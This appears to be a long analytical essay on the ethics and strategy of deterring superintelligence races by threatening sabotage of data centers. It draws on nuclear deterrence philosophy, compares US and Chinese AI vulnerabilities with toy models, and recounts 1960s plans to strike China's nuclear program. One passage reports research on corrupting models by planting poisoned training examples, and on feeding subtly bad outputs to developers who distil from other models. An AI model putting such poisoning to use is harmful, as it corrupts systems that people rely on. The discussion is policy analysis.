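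Kavka thinks Premise 2 fails for deterrence, though it seems obvious in ordinary life. In his everyday example, a man decides to kill his neighbor if the neighbor insults him again. Even if the neighbor happens to stay polite, the man is nearly as bad as a murderer. Deterrence is different because people usually intend to do something because they want to do it or want what it will bring about. A deterrer wants only the effect of having the intention, and if the intention works, the deterrer never has to act on it.

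A leader who is both good and rational cannot sincerely intend to retaliate, because they know there would be conclusive reasons against retaliating when the time came. The leader would have to become a worse person, or hand the decision to somebody vengeful or to a machine. Kavka accepts that it could be right for good people to try to corrupt themselves for this purpose.

### Objections to holding cities hostage

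Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian, thought that no good result could justify threatening civilians. In *The Just War* (1968) he imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody died on the roads, because every driver had found a baby tied to the front bumper. He argued that this would be wrong even if it worked perfectly, because it would use the babies to control the drivers.

Ramsey's comparison is a little unfair, since the babies would suffer just from being tied there, whereas most people in Moscow and New York went about their lives normally. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) counts people who suffer psychologically from being held hostage among the victims of deterrence, but he is mainly concerned about those who would die if it failed. Ramsey did not reject all nuclear deterrence. He would have allowed threats against military forces, and he recognized that an enemy would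 fear for its cities whatever the weapons were aimed at.

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez took a stricter view in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that a conditional intention is already a real choice. Someone who has resolved to kill if attacked has made that choice, even if they hope the attack never comes. They also denied that anyone could weigh the expected good of deterrence against the wrong of such an intention on a common scale. They concluded that the Western nuclear powers should give up their deterrents, even if the Soviet Union kept its own and came to dominate them.

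The American Catholic bishops accepted much of this reasoning but not its conclusion. Their pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace* (USCCB, 1983), rejects killing city populations, even in retaliation, and rejects any intention to kill innocent people as part of deterrence. US officials had told the bishops that American strategy did not target Soviet civilians as such. This did not satisfy the bishops, because the war plan included 60 military targets in Moscow alone. Attacking enough such targets would kill about as many people as attacking the cities directly.

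The bishops still gave deterrence their "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". The conditions were that deterrence serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, that the United States seek enough weapons to deter rather than superiority, and that deterrence be a step toward disarmament. Ten years later, USCCB's *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace* reported that some people wanted the bishops to withdraw this acceptance because the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to eliminate their weapons.

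In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) argued that a country fighting a just war may attack civilians only in a "supreme emergency", when it has no other way to avoid an imminent defeat that would be a moral disaster. He thought Britain was in this position when it faced Nazi Germany alone, but no longer was by 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting. By his reasoning, most of the German civilians whom British bombers killed died without moral justification. He also thought that leaders who order such attacks must accept that they are guilty of a crime, even in a real emergency.

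Walzer took a similar view of nuclear deterrence, which he considered wrong but necessary. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* says he approved of it reluctantly, because threatening a terrible evil was defensible compared with doing it. McMahan considers it absurd to say that a country threatens to use nuclear weapons in order not to use them, since a country that gave them up could not use them at all. Other critics say that the emergency exception contradicts Walzer's own objections to utilitarianism, but Lund's *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (2011) rejects this charge.

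### Risk and intention

McMahan also opposed nuclear deterrence, but he thought premise 2 was a poor reason to oppose it. If the ban on intending a massacre has exceptions, the good that deterrence does might justify one, and the argument becomes a dispute about consequences. An absolute ban would make running a successful deterrent just as wrong as fighting a nuclear war. McMahan doubted that even the bishops believed this, because they conditionally accepted deterrence but would never have conditionally accepted the burning of cities.

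He tested the premise with two imaginary countries, Sinceria, whose leaders fully intend to retaliate if attacked, and Incertia, whose leaders have scruples and deliberately leave the question open. Incertia's enemies sense this and are more likely to attack. Suppose that Sinceria has a 2 percent chance of being attacked and would certainly retaliate, while Incertia has a 10 percent chance of being attacked and would retaliate half the time. Incertia then has a 5 percent chance of committing the massacre, compared with Sinceria's 2 percent, yet only Sinceria's leaders have the forbidden intention.

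McMahan concluded that the real objection to nuclear deterrence is that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing something wrong, or to support a policy under which one's government might do it. This objection can be outweighed, and its strength depends partly on how large the risk is.

The philosopher David Lewis accepted Kavka's reasoning but denied that it described real nuclear deterrence. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) pointed out that a president who had just suffered a nuclear attack would not know how much of the country was left or how many weapons the enemy had yet to fire. Attacking those weapons might save millions of lives, so some kinds of retaliation might be right. Lewis thought that officers could intend to do only what was right at the time and still frighten any enemy enough to deter it.

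Lewis developed this into a defense of aiming at weapons in *Finite Counterforce*, a shortened version of which appeared as Lewis (1986), *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT*. NUTS, for "Nuclear Use Theorists", was a rude name for strategists who planned to fight a nuclear war by destroying enemy forces. Lewis wanted to buy only as many weapons as assured destruction required. If deterrence failed, the United States would aim them at the enemy's remaining weapons and accept a less effective attack to kill fewer people. The enemy would still worry about its cities, much as a burglar would avoid a house with a tiger in it even if told the tiger was tame.

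### Kavka's premises and the data center

The table applies the four premises to a threat against a city and to one against a data center with no on-site staff or outside customers.

| Premise | City | Isolated data center |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Carrying out the threat would be wrong | Yes | Not necessarily |
| 2. It is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do | So the intention is wrong | So the intention is wrong only if the attack is |
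| 3. The threat may be the only way to prevent a disaster | Plausible during the Cold War | Less clear, since states could negotiate or prepare for a rival's AI |
| 4. It is right to prevent a disaster if the risk of an atrocity is small | Supports the threat if deterrence is reliable | Supports the threat if war is very unlikely |

The paradox depends on premise 1. If disabling the data center would be permissible, premise 2 gives no reason against intending to do it, and the paradox does not arise. Lewis makes the same point about nuclear retaliation. A decent government could then make the threat sincerely, without corrupting anybody or handing the decision to a machine.

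If disabling the data center would be wrong, however, the government cannot use Kavka's defense. Sabotage, unlike burning a city, is useful to the attacker in itself, so intending it is much more like an ordinary intention to do wrong. Kavka agrees that such an intention is usually as bad as the act.

### Three possible attacks

The usual way to judge an attack that may harm civilians is the principle of double effect, which Catholic moralists developed in the Middle Ages. In Walzer's account, such an attack is permissible if it is a legitimate act of war, its direct effect is acceptable, the harm to civilians is neither the attacker's aim nor a means to it, and the good it does compensates for the harm. The last requirement is called proportionality.

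Walzer thought the doctrine of double effect made killing civilians too easy to excuse, so he added that attackers must also try to reduce the harm, even at some risk to themselves. His example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to clear cellars with grenades. Richards shouted into each cellar first in case a family was hiding there, although German soldiers might have heard him and come out shooting.

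Even some nuclear attacks might pass these tests. McMahan thinks a limited nuclear strike on a remote military base could conceivably be proportionate, and Kenny says in *The Logic of Deterrence* that the traditional rules of war do not forbid using nuclear depth charges against submarines. A cyberattack on an unstaffed data center with no outside customers would do far less harm than either.

Walzer's closest example is the heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which the Allies feared would help Germany build an atomic bomb. In 1943 they sent commandos rather than bombers, partly to protect Norwegian civilians. Thirty-four men died in a failed first attempt, but a second team wrecked the plant without casualties. After Germany restored production and tightened security, American aircraft bombed the plant and killed 22 civilians. Walzer thought the bombing was justified by that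 point.

By the same reasoning, a state should try to sabotage an AI project with hackers or agents before it considers missiles. If it uses missiles, it should warn any staff first, even though this might give the owner time to copy the model elsewhere. But the Vemork raid took place during a war that Germany had started. Double effect applies to acts that are already legitimate, so sabotage in peacetime needs its own justification.

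A saboteur might stop a training run by attacking a site that hospitals also depend on. McMahan describes a common test for whether an attacker intends civilian deaths, which is to ask whether the plan would work just as well if no civilians were there. If the hospitals kept running, the attack would still stop the training run, so the harm to patients is a side effect. But if the saboteur chose the site because a medical emergency would put pressure on the government, the saboteur would be using the patients' suffering as a means, and the threat would be a smaller version of the threat to a city.

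Even harm that is only a side effect has to be proportionate, and this is very hard to judge with AI. Suppose that the outage would kill 100 patients, that a dangerous project would kill a million people, and that sabotage has a 50 percent chance of preventing this. If there is a 10 percent chance that the project is dangerous, sabotage saves 50,000 lives on average. If the chance is one in 10,000, sabotage saves only 50 lives on average, fewer than the outage would kill, so it is disproportionate. But if a dangerous project might kill all eight billion people on Earth, sabotage saves 400,000 lives on average even at one in 10,000. A government that takes human extinction seriously could therefore judge almost any attack proportionate.

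The bishops faced a similar problem with nuclear targets and thought it perverse to excuse a million "indirect" deaths because the victims lived near something of military value. Walzer's extra requirement helps because it applies even when the numbers look favorable. The saboteur would have to try a cyberattack that targets only the training run, even if a missile were more reliable, and give the hospitals time to move their systems if possible. Walzer does not require precautions that would almost certainly make the attack fail, so he might still permit an attack on the whole site as a last resort.

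A developer that put its training run in the same building as hospital systems to discourage an attack would share the blame for any harm to the patients. Walzer says much the same about Germany, which endangered French civilians by using French factories for its war. The developer's share of the blame would not reduce the care that the saboteur owes the patients, who did not choose this arrangement.

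If a saboteur threatens to kill researchers, the doctrine of double effect cannot excuse the killing, because the deaths are the means by which the plan works. The saboteur would have to argue that the researchers are already combatants, which is hard to maintain before any weapon exists.

Kavka's paradox also applies here, although far fewer lives are at stake. A threat to kill researchers might persuade enough of them to leave a dangerous project that nobody would have to carry out the threat. If the threat failed, killing them would still slow the project, so officials would have a stronger reason to carry it out than to burn a city after a nuclear attack.

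A government might claim that a supreme emergency justified killing researchers or cutting off hospitals, since MAIM's supporters describe a rival's superintelligence as a threat to national survival. Walzer's discussion of Hiroshima suggests how he might answer. American officials defended the bomb as a way to avoid a bloodier invasion of Japan, but the invasion seemed necessary only because they insisted on unconditional surrender. Walzer argued that they owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation first. Similarly, before a state that is itself racing toward superintelligence claims to have no alternative, it should at least offer to stop if its rival does.

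### A threat that is easier to carry out

Threatening cities is hard to justify because destroying them would be horrific, but the same horror makes the people who would have to carry out the threat reluctant to do so. A president who could hardly bear to order the destruction of Moscow might approve a cyberattack on a data center as a routine decision. If McMahan is right that the risk of wrongdoing matters most, a fair comparison of the two threats has to include how likely each is to be carried out.

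A policy of sabotaging data centers could be more dangerous than nuclear deterrence, even though each attack would kill far fewer people than nuclear retaliation, because an attack could start a nuclear war. Suppose a nuclear deterrent has a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending in retaliation that kills 100 million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. Suppose a policy of sabotage leads to an attack in 30 percent of years and each attack kills 50 people. The expected toll is 15 deaths a year. But if each attack also has a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 100 million, the toll rises to about 300,000, almost all of it from the risk of war rather than the attacks themselves. These numbers are invented and leave out any disasters the two threats prevent.

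Lewis and the bishops both worried that a strong ability to destroy enemy weapons could make a first strike tempting. Lewis proposed keeping the force too small to make a first strike tempting and using it only after an attack. A saboteur cannot wait for an attack, because sabotage is useful only before the rival finishes its project. MAIM therefore keeps the pressure to act early that Lewis was trying to remove.

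A state that sabotages a data center also has less evidence of wrongdoing than a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack. That country may be wrong about who attacked it, but it knows that a terrible crime has taken place. The owner of a data center has only built something, and may not intend to harm anyone. If one in four suspected projects is dangerous, a state that sabotages all of them is mostly attacking people who have done nothing to deserve it.

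### Coercion or self-defense

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticized MAIM, calling its threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and its rivals are only trying to preserve some balance of power. They also consider sabotage proportionate to a bid for complete power.

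Both descriptions could be accurate. A threat meant to change a rival's behavior is coercive even when the state making it is acting in self-defense, just as a homeowner who points a gun at a burglar is coercing him. It matters more whether the builder has done something that makes it morally liable to attack.

Farrell's *Justification of Deterrent Violence* bases the right of self-defense on the attacker's wrongful conduct. On this view, someone who knowingly and wrongfully forces another person to choose which of them will be harmed can be made to bear the harm himself. Farrell argues that the same reasoning justifies some violence meant to deter. In the case of AI, this reasoning would support sabotage only if building superintelligence is wrongful and forces that choice on rivals.

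A builder that openly planned to conquer its rivals would meet the first condition. A builder with peaceful intentions might also meet it if it was likely to lose control of its AI, because it would be risking other people's lives without their consent. The argument about recklessness is probably stronger in practice, since a rival may be able to see how carelessly a project is run without knowing what its owner intends. It also applies to the saboteur if its own project is equally reckless, and then each side could claim to be defending itself against the other.

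Walzer would be harder to persuade. In a preface added in 2006, he argued that states should use military force against the evil that others are doing, rather than the evil they are capable of. He was more permissive about force short of war, such as the no-fly zones and inspections imposed on Iraq after 1991, because it avoids war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. A cyberattack that damaged only a training run might count as force short of war, but a missile attack on a nuclear-armed state clearly would not. Even for force short of war, Walzer had in mind brutal governments that had already committed aggression or mass murder, and a lead in AI alone does not meet that standard.

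Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as they understand the danger, and note that MAD would have seemed absurd in 1930. They may be right, but acceptance would not make sabotage moral, since governments have accepted many things that were wrong. Their practical proposals do more to answer the objection. If states discussed in advance which projects were unacceptable and allowed inspections, a builder would have fair warning and a way to show that its work was harmless. The threat would also be less unilateral if several countries made it together, as Walzer recommends for containing dangerous governments.

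### When the threat depends on fear of war

A threat to data centers may be too weak to deter a state unless the state also fears that sabotage could lead to war. In that case, the people in both countries' cities are at risk along with the data centers, as they are under nuclear deterrence.

The saboteur still differs from the nuclear deterrer in that it need not intend to kill anyone, even if its sabotage fails, so Premise 2 does not condemn it. But Premise 2 does not condemn Incertia either, and Incertia's scrupulous leaders were more likely than Sinceria's to commit a massacre. If McMahan's example is convincing, a government cannot defend a dangerous threat just by saying that it never decided to start a war.

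It also matters whether the risk of war is a side effect of the threat or the reason the threat works. Suppose both governments were certain that sabotage would never escalate. If the rival would still abandon its project, the danger to cities is a side effect that the saboteur can sincerely regret. If the rival would go ahead instead, the saboteur is relying on that danger and using the people in those cities much as Ramsey's traffic planners used the babies, without wanting any of them to die.

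A paradox about risk remains. It would be wrong to start a nuclear war over a training run, yet it might be right to make a threat that works only because such a war could follow. Kavka's premise 4 allows the threat if the risk is small enough. Suppose that an unchecked project has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that the threat halves that chance. If the threat also adds a 1 percent chance of war, the total risk falls to 3.5 percent. If it adds 3 percent, the total rises to 5.5 percent, and the threat does more harm than good.

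Nobody can estimate these chances well. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how a state might risk nuclear war by firing missiles at the wrong data center because its rival had begun to hide its most advanced work. They also expect an unrestrained race to raise the danger of nuclear escalation, and cannot say which would be worse. A government could avoid most of this danger by threatening only cyberattacks on isolated training runs. That threat would be the easiest to justify, but a determined rival might ignore it.

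## Deterrence between AI rivals who are not equally vulnerable

A threat of sabotage may stop one state from racing for superintelligence while its rival carries on. Two states are unequally vulnerable when one could hurt or disarm the other much more easily than the other could hurt or disarm it. With AI this can happen in several ways, and a state may be safer than its rival in one respect but more exposed in another.

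### Forms of unequal vulnerability

Exposure is how easily an attack could stop a state's AI program. A program that needs one giant data center is more exposed than one that could move among ten. Visibility is how much a rival can find out about the program, including where it is and what it is working on. Dependence is how much of the state's economy and armed forces would fail if the AI systems they use failed.

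The other two forms concern both sides. States differ in their ability to sabotage each other with hackers, agents, missiles or control over something the other needs to buy. One state's AI program may also be close to superintelligence while the other's is years away.

These forms of vulnerability affect each other. A flimsy building is safe from a rival that doesn't know it exists, and even perfect intelligence is of little use to a state that can't attack. A single vulnerability score would therefore hide most of the important information.

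### How the American and Chinese programs compare

The gap in hardware is the easiest to measure. The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a simulation of attacks on AI hardware, puts China's share of the world's total at about 14 percent. If the two figures measure the same thing, the United States has more than five times as much computing power as China.

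In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study the Horinger campus, which the Chinese company Huawei has built in Inner Mongolia. They worked out how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, and from this estimated that the buildings could run the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common American AI chip. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

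Smaller sites can make a program harder to destroy. By August 2026 Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, had used only about 11 percent of the existing stock of its main chip, Huawei's 910C, so a missile attack on it would leave most of those chips untouched. An attack on Colossus 2 would destroy far more computing power, but the United States also has far more elsewhere.

China's greatest weakness is probably its supply of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the memory its chips need as it could get at home in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

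Chinese companies make up part of the difference by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented computing power at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about 12 times as much as Horinger, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A government can shut off rented chips without attacking anybody. In November 2026 the United States issued rules to restrict such remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An export rule might therefore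 delay a Chinese laboratory as much as fairly successful sabotage would.

China has some leverage of its own. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study that predicted China would delay shipments of the generators and transformers that American data centers need, especially if China thought the United States was close to superintelligence. The study also described an attack, with the details removed, that might cost $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* argues that China's control over rare earths and other critical materials gives it less leverage than the United States has from its control over chips, because buyers can more easily find substitutes for the materials.

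In some ways, China can see its rival's work more easily than the United States can. Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that security at American laboratories is shockingly lax and that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. Leading Chinese companies have close ties to their government, which faces fewer limits on monitoring employees than the American government does. But these companies publish many of their models, so outsiders can learn a good deal about their capabilities. Even so, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025.

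Satellite images are good at showing how large a site is, but not what it is used for. Cottier and Bye could tell that one part of the Horinger campus was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips, because it had too few cooling towers. But their 90 percent range for the rest of the campus runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and satellite images cannot show whether those chips are running an intelligence recursion or a chatbot. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without collecting much more information, and expresses hope that the government has a credible secret estimate.

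*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* concludes that a Chinese missile campaign against American AI would be almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more targets than the United States would, with forces less able to fight far from home. If it also attacked the Taiwanese factories that supply American companies, it would lose chips that Chinese companies smuggle in. An American campaign against Chinese AI would be easier, but still an enormous task against a nuclear power.

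Rivals may be more evenly matched in cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research on corrupting a model by planting false examples in its training data. The number of examples needed was nearly the same regardless of the data set's size, so a small AI program could use this method against a giant one. The method might be especially useful against Chinese developers, many of whom train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). An American company that recognized these developers could in principle feed them subtly bad answers.

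Dependence on AI is the hardest form of vulnerability to compare. American forces and infrastructure already use AI, and a large part of American computing power is within a few miles of the Pentagon, according to Defense.info. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* warns that a large share of a country's economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen huge campuses. China is also pushing hard to spread AI through its economy, so it may become just as dependent. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) expects states to use propaganda to stir up local opposition to each other's data centers, but China's government probably has less to fear from this than the American government does.

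Finally, the United States is ahead, though not by much. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025. Parekh (2026), a commentator, suggests in the newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that the November restrictions are stretching the American lead to nine months, from between three and six. That is one person's rough estimate, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how good their unreleased models are.

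| Form | United States | China | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Very large sites, but many of them | Smaller sites, with much computing power rented abroad | How well the best sites would resist hackers and insiders |
| Visibility | Weak laboratory security | Closed laboratories, but many published models | Whether either has a large secret project |
| Dependence | Armed forces and infrastructure already use AI | Strong push to use AI throughout the economy | How much would fail without the best models |
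| Ability to sabotage | Stronger long-range forces and control over chips | Skilled espionage and some control over electrical equipment | What each side's hackers can do with the latest AI |
| Distance between programs | Ahead by months | Behind, with much less computing power | Whether a recursion would widen the gap |

Which country is more vulnerable depends on the kind of attack. The United States seems easier to spy on and to sabotage secretly, while China seems easier to bomb and to cut off from chips.

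### When denial deters only one side

In the earlier model of a racing state, denial alone deters a state only if its chance of being stopped is above 0.90. This assumes that success is worth 100, that trying costs 10 and that the state does not fear its rival. Now suppose that sabotage would stop the leader with a chance of 0.95 and the follower with a chance of 0.50. The leader would lose 5 on average by racing, so it stays out, while the follower would gain 40 on average and therefore races.

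This gives the leader a new reason for fear. If it would lose 50 whenever the follower succeeded, it now loses an average of 25 by staying out. It would still lose more by racing, about 29, because sabotage is so likely to stop its project. The leader can do better by changing the odds. It might spend another 10 on hardening or hiding its project, to reduce its chance of being stopped to 0.80. Or it might attack the follower's project before the follower protects it, to raise the chance of stopping it from 0.50 to 0.80.

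| Leader's choice | Leader's average loss |
|---|---|
| Stay out | 25 |
| Race with the project as exposed as before | 29 |
| Harden or hide the project, then race | 20 |
| Attack early, and stay out | 10, plus the risk of war |

If the leader puts the risk of war at less than 10, attacking early is its best choice. If it puts the risk at more than 15, attacking is worse than doing nothing. A follower might feel safe with a 0.50 chance of being stopped, but its safety gives the leader a reason to act.

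Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. The danger would be greater between unequal rivals. If the United States secured its laboratories against Chinese hackers and agents, China would have to choose between accepting American progress and attempting a missile campaign, the kind of attack it is least able to carry out.

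For physical attacks, the positions of the two countries may be reversed. If American missiles had a 95% chance of stopping a Chinese project, and Chinese missiles had only a 50% chance of stopping an American one, China, the follower, would be more vulnerable. The same arithmetic applies with the countries switched, so being exposed gives a state a reason to strike whether it is ahead or behind. However, an exposed follower has less time to act, because the leader will probably finish first.

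The example also assumes that the follower would succeed unless sabotaged. Suppose instead that it is so far behind that it would have only a 10 percent chance of success even if left alone. With a 50 percent chance of being stopped, its chance of winning is 5 percent. An attempt that costs 10 is then worth only 5, so the follower doesn't try. If it did, the leader would expect to lose only 2.5, which would hardly justify a war.

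This may be the calmest arrangement, as long as the follower is good at sabotage. Denial keeps the leader from racing, and the follower is too weak to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing between racing and pausing, also treats the gap between them as essential. A leader with a large advantage may be able to pause, while a follower is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The calm would not last if the follower improved. In the example, it starts racing again once its chance of success without sabotage exceeds one in five.

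### What inspections would change

If both states accepted inspections, the leader could stay out without worrying that the follower was racing in secret. Barnett and Scher argue that stability between saboteurs requires each to have enough visibility and ability to sabotage, and that states could increase both. In the example, inspections might raise the follower's chance of being stopped from 0.50 to 0.95, which would deter it too.

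The follower has little reason to agree to this. It would give up an attempt worth 40, and the leader would gain at most 25, which is too little to compensate it. The bargain becomes possible if both sides seriously fear losing control of superintelligence. If this fear halved the value they place on success, from 100 to 50, the follower's attempt would be worth only 15. The leader could then offer it chips or technology worth 20 in return for accepting inspections, and both would gain, provided the leader still considered an early attack too risky.

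*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more equal version of this bargain, which would use AI chips designed to enforce agreed rules. Each group of states could disable much of the others' computing power by refusing to renew an operating license. This power would not be expected to be used often, but is meant to give lagging states some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. It would also give rivals with very different cyber and missile capabilities a similar ability to stop each other without breaking into anything or killing anyone. The paper notes that such guarantees might fail if the states' technology and economies drifted too far apart.

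An inspection system with equal terms for the United States and China could still leave China more exposed, because both sides would have to trust the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a shared data center where inspectors could check what a developer had been doing by repeating part of its work. It warns that any company in the supply chain might have hidden a weakness in the hardware, and that solving this problem could take years of joint work. China would probably have more reason to worry, since the best chips come from American companies and their partners.

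Inspections would also help a saboteur choose targets. An American inspector who visited every large Chinese data center would learn much more than satellites can show, while a Chinese inspector might learn relatively little that Chinese spies did not already know. China would therefore give up more secrecy, which is another reason it might ask for something in return, such as an assured supply of chips.

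### A state with almost no frontier AI

Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and skilled hackers but very little of the world's most advanced AI. If it sabotaged American or Chinese AI projects, it would have little to lose from retaliation against its own. AI deterrence between Russia and the United States would therefore be mutual only if the United States threatened something other than Russian AI projects.

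Suppose Russia would gain 40 by sabotaging an American project and has a 50 percent chance of being identified, and that the United States never blames it wrongly. To deter Russia, retaliation would have to do it more than 80 in harm. If Russia values its own AI projects at 5, destroying all of them would do only a small part of that harm. The rest would have to come from sanctions, cyberattacks on other targets or military force. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses to theft and sabotage, including sanctions and diplomatic consequences, and regards the lack of such a strategy as a significant gap. But Russia is already under heavy American sanctions, so the United States has fewer new ones to threaten.

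Access to AI could be a more useful incentive. *Sovereign by necessity?* observes that almost every country other than the United States and China gets its most capable AI from foreign companies, through cloud and similar services. A supplier can attach conditions to this access, and the United Arab Emirates has accepted some in its partnership with the United States. A country that relied on American models would have a reason not to sabotage the development of the next one. Such an arrangement would be much harder to make with Russia, which has little access to lose and would not believe that it could keep any it was given.

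*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* suggests that the leader of a nuclear power without its own AI infrastructure might feel forced to threaten U.S. and Chinese AI projects, to gain time to negotiate from a position of strength. Such a state has little AI to restrain in exchange, so it would probably bargain over something else, such as territory or sanctions. Its demands might be unrelated to how dangerous a project was. It could also begin with easier targets than those in Tennessee. The Modern War Institute suggests that Russia may find new ways to threaten data centers in Europe.

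A third saboteur can also upset the balance between the first two. Suppose China had an 80 percent chance of stopping an American project, which is not enough to deter the United States. If Russia independently had a 60 percent chance of stopping the same project, the combined chance would be 92 percent, which is enough. If Russia left Chinese projects alone, the United States would give up racing while China could continue. American leaders would then have the same reasons to harden, hide or strike as the exposed leader in the earlier example, and they might aim some of those strikes at Russia. The combined chance would be lower if a failed Russian attack led the developer to tighten its security before China tried.

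### The follower who would rather copy

Inequality between rivals may make sabotage less likely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller imagines a fast follower that would rather copy American research than destroy it. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether the US government could control an AGI that a private company had built.

Chinese companies already follow this strategy in part. Their growing use of distillation could undercut American restrictions on chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026). Theft would go further, since a spy who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. One reader of Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing weights could also count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Unlike most sabotage, it would leave the victim's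 project intact and give the attacker a useful model.

Suppose a follower can either sabotage the leader's project or steal from it, and would lose 100 if the leader got far ahead. Sabotage has a 50 percent chance of preventing this but adds an expected loss of 20 from the risk of war, so the follower expects to lose 70. If theft gives it a 60 percent chance of keeping up, it expects to lose only 40 and has no reason to attack. But if better security cuts that chance below 30 percent, sabotage becomes the better choice.

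Copying can also discourage the leader. Suppose success is worth 100 to the leader if it keeps the results to itself but only 20 if the follower copies them, which happens half the time. Success is then worth 60 on average. If trying still costs 10 and the leader does not fear the rival, the chance of sabotage needed to deter the leader falls from 0.90 to about 0.83.

The main weakness of Mueller's case is that a stolen model still needs chips to run on. Delaney objects that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even with the same models. With a fifth as many chips, China could run only about a fifth as many copies of an AI researcher. During an intelligence recursion, an equal start might therefore turn into a growing American lead. If the shortage meant only half of successful thefts let the follower keep up, the 60 percent chance in the example would fall to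 30 percent, and sabotage would be as attractive as theft.

American policy now seems to be closing off the fast follower's options. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US government and American AI companies are clamping down on methods Chinese developers have long relied on. These measures should slow China down, which may make it too weak to race, but they could also make patience less attractive to Beijing. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the restrictions give China more reason to speed up its own chip development, which would make it less exposed to American pressure in the long run.

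Delaney suggests that those who favor MAIM not pursue the very highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects, and their cyberattacks would be more likely to work, so they would have less need for missiles. The weaknesses would also help a fast follower steal models. But a government that believes it can win has little reason to leave these weaknesses in place, and criminals could use them too.

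Mazarr finds that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. A government with that view would be unlikely to risk a war over an American data center. Mazarr wrote before the November restrictions, however, and China's confidence that it can keep up may depend on the chips and models that the United States is now trying to withhold.

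## The United States and China as unequal nuclear rivals

China was the weaker side of a nuclear rivalry with the United States long before either country built advanced AI. In the 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program but decided against it, although fear of Chinese bombs had little to do with the decision. For decades afterward, China relied on a force so small that a surprise attack might have destroyed all of it.

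### The debate over attacking China's program

One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a history based on declassified records, reports that Kennedy mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. An April 1963 study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, included in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), described possible measures ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack. The Chiefs thought that acting alone could bring retaliation and escalation, and that Soviet cooperation might be decisive.

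The Soviets refused to help. When an American envoy raised the subject in July 1963, Nikita Khrushchev answered that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. Two months later Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could get that far inland without the Chinese shooting them down. The Joint Chiefs also drew up a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

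Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the most careful case against attacking China's nuclear sites. He thought a nuclear China would stay cautious because American forces could devastate it and it could do little to the United States in return. In April 1964 he added that an attack might miss important sites and would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He did think an attack would have one large benefit, because it would give India and Japan less reason to build their own bombs.

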